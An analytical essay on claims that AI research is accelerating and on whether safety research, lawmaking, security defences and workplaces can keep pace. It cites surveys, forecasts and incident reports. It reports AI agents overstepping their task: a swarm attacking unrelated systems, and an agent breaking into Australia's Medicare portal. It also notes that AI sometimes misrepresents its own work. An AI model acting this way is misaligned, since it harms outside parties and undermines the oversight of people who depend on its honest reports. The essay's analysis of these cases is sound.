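These are large gains in seven months, but they measure how much agents can do, not how fast research advances. If agents did 46% of all research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.9 times as fast. The true effect is probably smaller, because the 46% covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to hand over. In *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind such measures. By August, its agents were working 3.1 days for every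 day of human work, but high-level planning was only a minimal part of their output. The company ran more experiments than ever, but it also had much more computing power.

Other companies describe the same trend in ways that are hard to compare. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic as saying that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. They also quote Google as saying that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas, though how much they use it varies by task. Outsiders can learn from Google's statement how widely the company uses AI, but not whether its research has sped up.

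The loop also needs new ideas, and the evidence that AI can supply them is thin. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. They note that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference, so the result shows that AI can carry out the whole process, not that its ideas match the best human ones. In some situations AI predicts better than experts which research ideas will work, but it also sometimes misrepresents its own work, so people have to check it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a test of six models on 11 tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, such as drafting short research articles, and conclude that AI can't yet automate those jobs.

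AI can speed up research even if it produces few new ideas. When a laboratory's researchers have plenty of ideas but too little time to test them, agents that write the code and monitor the experiments help a lot. But this help reaches its limit once people can no longer supply good ideas fast enough.

### A step up can look like acceleration

A sustained acceleration requires the pace of progress to keep rising, but most of the evidence so far concerns a single rise. Epoch AI has seen a single rise like this before, in its index of the best models from all developers. After the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, the index climbed in a straight line at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability.

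A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold early in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Although neither company speeds up, their combined growth rises from 4.1-fold in the first year to 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, and it can never exceed tenfold.

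Some forecasts from November assume that the acceleration will continue. Cotra points out that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks AI research is speeding up several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of self-improving AI. He also quotes Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that AI would lead the company's research in mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

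These forecasts are not independent. Cotra and Mowshowitz both wrote about METR's report, and Todd's extrapolation uses data from the same company. If METR has overestimated the speed-up, Cotra and Mowshowitz both start from the wrong pace, so their agreement adds little evidence.

### What to look for by the end of 2027

The economist William Nordhaus demonstrated a good way to test such claims in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He asked how economic statistics would change if computers were about to make growth explode. Productivity would grow faster and faster, for example, and a rising share of income would go to the owners of machines and software instead of to workers. When he checked the figures, most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that no explosion was near. His data are too old to tell us much about present AI, but anyone can repeat the tests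 with newer figures.

| Observation by the end of 2027 | If acceleration is sustained | If it was a single step | In autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace compared with 2024–25 | Well above 2 and rising | Still about 2 | About 2 |
| Other companies | Most speed up too | No common pattern | METR gets 1.4 for all developers together, Anthropic included |
| The tasks agents do worst | Agents take over most of them | People still do most of them | 25% success at one such task at OpenAI |
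| New research ideas | AI matches the best human work | AI mainly tests human ideas | An AI-written paper has passed review at a workshop |

The first row would be the most informative, as long as the company's computing power doesn't also start to grow faster. METR's current estimate ranges from 1.5 to 2.8, so a rise to 2.5 would be hard to distinguish from no change, but a rise to 4 would be obvious.

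The claim now does well on the first check because it has measurable quantities and at least one dated forecast, which is more than Good's successors could offer for decades.

The claim that AI research will speed itself up doesn't yet pass the check on extrapolation. One year of faster progress at one company is equally consistent with a sustained acceleration and a single step. The growth equation has a real threshold, at returns of one, but nobody can say which side of it AI research is on, because most of the estimates allow for both. It's also unclear how much other constraints will slow the process. If the shortage of computing power for experiments is as severe as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies, software alone can't keep the loop going, however good the automated researchers become.

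It is reasonable to believe that AI is already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and that an explosion is possible. The evidence doesn't justify being certain of one or ruling it out. Even a sustained acceleration would show only that change is speeding up. Whether anything fails as a result depends on how quickly governments, employers and safety researchers can respond, which Anthropic's progress doesn't measure.

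## Apply the checks to the claim that society and safety work cannot keep up with AI

People who say that AI is moving too fast disagree about who is falling behind. In June 2026 Amodei wrote about lawmakers. He argued that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses. By September he was writing about safety researchers, and he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. In November he outlined laws that would require companies to do this.

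MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a broader claim. They expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The danger, they argue, is that technology speeds up while human thought, conversation and institutional timetables do not. If everything in history ran ten times as fast, the same events would just happen sooner. They compare the uneven speed-up to living through the last hundred years while awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part, wrote that he and the others would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

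The comparison shows how bad things would be if people and institutions didn't speed up at all, but it doesn't measure how fast they can go. MacAskill and Moorhouse give one real example. An American advisory meeting on the first Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator has to give 15 days' public notice. If so, changing that rule could shorten the delay, though no rule change would make people think ten times as fast.

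### Four absorbers

Nobody can measure how much change "society" can absorb. The claim can be tested only if it is about a specific group or institution, and the main ones differ in almost every way.

| Absorber | What arrives | Buffer | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | New models and new ways for them to misbehave | Harmful things that models can't yet do | Serious harm from a fault that researchers had not found or could not fix |
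| Lawmaking | Uses of AI that no specific law covers | General law, such as liability for carelessness | Repeated harm that nobody has the legal power to stop |
| Security defences | Weaknesses that AI systems can find and exploit | Weaknesses that no attacker has used yet | Intrusions that spread faster than owners can respond |
| Workplaces | Tasks that AI can do | Retirements, vacancies and savings | Lasting unemployment or lower pay in the affected occupations |

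Safety research has an unusual buffer, which shrinks as AI improves. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. He believes that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. If he is right, the buffer was the agents' limited abilities, and it will be smaller with the next models because they will be more capable.

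He worried that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, such a swarm could be capable of taking over the whole internet and doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is more specific than most warnings about AI. But he said only that a swarm "could be capable" of this, so he won't be proved wrong if no such attack happens in 2027. To check his claim, someone would have to test the best agents of that time on a sealed network.

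### Changes that have to wait and changes that don't

A change has to wait for a rate-limiting absorber, but it can go ahead without waiting for others. The licensing office, for example, had 175 unprocessed applications by the end of week 12. If shops need a licence to open, 175 shopkeepers are losing trade while they wait. If shops may open on the day they apply, 175 uninspected shops are already serving customers, and any unsafe ones could harm them.

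In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, however quickly the models improve. They separate four stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and organisations change how they work to get the benefit. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, and the last is usually the slowest. Factory owners, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to reorganise their factories around them.

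They call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are normal, which doesn't mean they expect it to matter little. They expect people to remain in control of it and to spend more and more of their working time supervising it. They want governments to focus on reducing uncertainty and on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In their view, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. They describe all this as a worldview and their median expectation, and attach no probabilities to it.

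Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position after another year and a half of progress. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still hold that the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace. They criticise AI executives for ignoring these bottlenecks, and critics of the industry for treating slower model progress as the main way to keep people safe. A third group, they say, correctly identifies the bottlenecks but treats them as a reason to leave existing institutions alone.

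They largely agree with Amodei about drug approval, which he worries will limit how fast society can absorb new advances. Both they and he want to reform the testing of new drugs so that patients benefit sooner.

### How far AI has got into workplaces

Surveys suggest that businesses are adopting AI gradually. A quarter of US businesses use it, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share that had not risen.

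These figures fit the view that organisations set the pace. But they don't measure how much AI does in each business that has adopted it, because one that drafts a single letter a month with AI counts the same as one that has rebuilt its whole operation around it.

Software companies adopted AI early and keep detailed records, so they offer a better test. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because developers today who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocompletion to agents that work alone.

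| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. From this pattern they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next, which means the two can hardly replace each other. If the two are weighted equally, doubling the AI's output raises the output of the next stage by 21%, and unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%. Output can rise further only if people work faster or AI takes over their part too.

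Customers may be a further bottleneck. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose from mid-2025 onward, sharply in two of them. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps found hardly any users. This may be because the new apps are poor or because people haven't had time to discover them, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for internal use and programs that people write only for themselves, so flat app use doesn't prove that all the extra code was wasted. But more coding doesn't necessarily mean more usable software either. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports increases in several kinds of public coding activity but notes that such counts don't establish how much additional usable software anyone produced.

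So far, releasing software has been a rate-limiting step. Companies have written far more code but released only modestly more finished products, and the rest of the code has had little effect on anyone outside those companies.

For workers, the protection is weaker than these results suggest, because employers, not workers, decide when to adopt AI. A firm that refuses to adopt it can also lose customers to one that does, just as the furniture towns lost jobs to Chinese imports without having adopted anything themselves.

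### Reviewers who could not read everything

People can also respond to a bottleneck by going around it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools, but the developers needed ten months to reach that target. The order itself had little effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept rising with months of practice, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

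The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person commented fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

| | Early 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
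| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| An AI tool reviewed | 19 | 260 |

Human reviewing grew by about two thirds, which would have been enough in an ordinary year, but the number of changes that no person looked at grew ninefold. He and his colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by letting work skip human review rather than by reviewing faster.

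The changes have caused no visible harm. The share that developers later had to reverse fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss faults that take a long time to surface, and they can't show whether anyone still understands the code. AI reviewers may have increased the company's review capacity faster than any hiring drive could, or unexamined code may be piling up without anyone measuring it. The company could find out which by having experienced developers read a random sample of the changes that only AI approved and count the serious faults.

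Programmers disagree about whether human code review is an obstacle or a safeguard. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), some think it keeps AI from delivering its promised gains, while others insist that people stay accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM tells its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". The same question will arise for other groups whose capacity AI could increase. If regulators or safety researchers rely on AI to keep up with AI, they too will process more cases, but the number of cases won't show whether their checks still work.

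### A breach that nobody had to adopt

Slow adoption protects people only from changes that need their consent. In June 2026 OpenAI was using an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, hadn't adopted the agent or agreed to any test.

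Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that the government released to parliament.

| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has a record of the incident | By 12 August | At most 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Staff notice the email | 11 September | 84 |
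| Staff confirm the weakness | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |

The damage seems to have been slight. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said officials did not believe the agent had reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But he said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026), the company apologised for what its models had done and for how it had handled the response.

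The timeline is better evidence about security defences than any survey of AI adoption. The agent acted within hours. The portal's owner learned of the break-in twelve weeks later through an email from the company whose agent it was, a warning that a malicious attacker would not have sent.

The delay doesn't show that defences can't go faster, because most of it came from habits that people can change without new technology. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective search through billions of test and training runs, but it could in principle watch such runs as they happen. At least 29 more days passed between its internal record and its email, and no technical limit explains that gap. The email then sat unread for a day and a half because it went to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They confirmed the weakness within four days of reading it, including a weekend.

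It is also only one case, so it can't show whether delays are getting longer. Multiplying the number of incidents per day by the average delay in days gives the number that victims don't yet know about. With a delay of 84 days, that is about 12 at any time if there is one incident a week, and 84 if there is one a day. If incidents become more frequent, companies and governments have to shorten the delay at least proportionally to keep that backlog from growing.

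Kapoor and colleagues have a partial answer to cases like this. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when somebody else's model misbehaves. They call resilience the most neglected part of AI safety. Their argument that organisations set the pace applies well to offices and hospitals that choose whether to use AI, but not to attacks, because the attacker sets the pace.

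### Laws that come too early or too late

Lawmaking is slow partly for good reasons. Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024 he thought detailed safety laws would probably miss the real risks, so Anthropic later supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. California, New York and Illinois passed such laws. By June 2026 he wanted mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. However, a review in the online law journal Jotwell takes Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to imply that safety laws against catastrophic AI would still be premature, because they would aim at the wrong targets.

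Both views can be right at different times. Lawmakers can write a good rule only after they know roughly what the danger is, and the rule helps only if it comes into force before the worst harm. If they need three years to put a rule in force and the danger becomes clear only two years before the worst harm, they will be late even if they work diligently. Faster AI progress shortens the warning time but not the time needed to make the rule.

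AI also changes more and more during a delay of fixed length. The length of task that AI can complete has been doubling about every 131 days. At that pace, a law that takes two years to pass will apply to systems that can do tasks nearly 50 times as long as those AI could do when lawmakers started. If the doubling time halved, the tasks would be more than 2,000 times as long.

That is alarming only for rules that depend on what AI can do at a particular moment. A law that makes companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness needs no update when the models improve. General law therefore works as a buffer, and it matters that new legislation doesn't weaken it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from liability. Both think liability alone is not enough. A lawsuit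 comes after the harm, and no court can make a company pay more than it owns.

### What slowing down would buy

If society and safety work can't speed up, the alternative is to slow AI development. Amodei argues that this would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes that spending an extra year or two on making models safe, before they reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. The delay would also give the public time to debate how to use AI.

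This is an argument about a level threshold, so a delay with no safety work in it would only postpone the danger.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports two delays that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. The company postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for the law.

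Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate what these steps would achieve. In the model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use the better methods developed in those six weeks.

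The waiting periods do more, because they interrupt the loop in which each model helps to build the next.

| Measure | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from a model that assumes AI research will speed itself up, which the evidence doesn't yet establish. If research doesn't speed itself up, the waits would matter less. The estimate of two to three days also covers only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. It doesn't count the six more weeks that the people guarding the new model against theft have before that model exists.

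By Amodei's own figures, it would be hard to gain a year or two. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies slowed down, they could gain at most a year, and probably less, before Chinese companies caught up. To gain more, governments would have to reach an agreement with China or slow its companies down, for instance by restricting chip exports, and Amodei wants to try both.

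Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so he wants companies to take the more drastic step of pausing AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how fast safety research can go. Amodei expects a year or two of extra work to make a great difference and Lifland expects to need many years, but neither has measured the absorption rate on which the answer depends.

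### Who gains from a slower pace

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for everyone to slow down. Karpf also doubts that the outside evaluators Amodei wants to place inside AI companies would be independent, because if they earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, many will end up applying for jobs there. Banking supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have legal powers that these evaluators would lack. Karpf is right about that difference, but supervisors with legal powers can still be slow, as Silicon Valley Bank's were.

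Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, also thinks Amodei is sincere, but rejects the premise that AI threatens a catastrophe. He argues that slower progress would solve several business problems that rapid model improvement creates for the leading companies. Investors didn't seem to mind the November announcement. Anthropic's shares, which had been listed for less than two weeks, rose by about 8% in early trading, according to Reuters figures in Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but a costly sacrifice would more often push a share price down. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was a sacrifice or just the normal gap between training runs.

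The critics have interests too. Companies that sell AI, or build products on it, lose money if the models improve more slowly. Kapoor and colleagues published their essay to launch a new research organisation that will study the bottlenecks they consider decisive. Mowshowitz and Thompson write newsletters for readers who already follow AI closely. These interests don't show who is right, but they are a reason to prefer evidence that people with opposing interests would accept, such as dates, counts and documents.

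### How to tell whether each absorber is falling behind

For workplaces, the figure to watch is how fast jobs disappear in the occupations most exposed to AI. Retirements alone can shrink an occupation by about 2.5% a year. If programming or customer service, for example, shrank at closer to 4% a year, as American manufacturing did after 2000, that would be a warning, especially if the people who lost those jobs were still earning less several years later. Amodei asks governments to collect much better data of this kind, which would also help critics test his claims.

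Lawmaking is falling behind if the time between the first documented harm of a given kind and the first binding rule against it grows from one kind of harm to the next. Ogburn found a long but constant delay for industrial accidents, and countries lived with it, though injured workers suffered for it. For agents that break into outside systems, this delay began by June 2026 at the latest. Australia's government plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

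For security defences, governments could publish how many days the owner took to find out about each intrusion by an AI agent, and the share of intrusions that owners discovered themselves. The first value would be 84 days, from the Medicare case. If the typical delay remains weeks long while agents become more capable and numerous, defences are falling behind.

Safety research is the hardest to measure, because nobody knows how many faults remain undiscovered. Researchers could plant known faults in each new generation of models and give auditors a fixed amount of time to find them. A falling success rate would mean that the difficulty of checking models is growing faster than researchers' ability to check them. Companies could also report how many serious known faults remained unfixed when they began training the next model. Outside evaluators with access to the companies could collect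 both figures, provided they were free to publish them.
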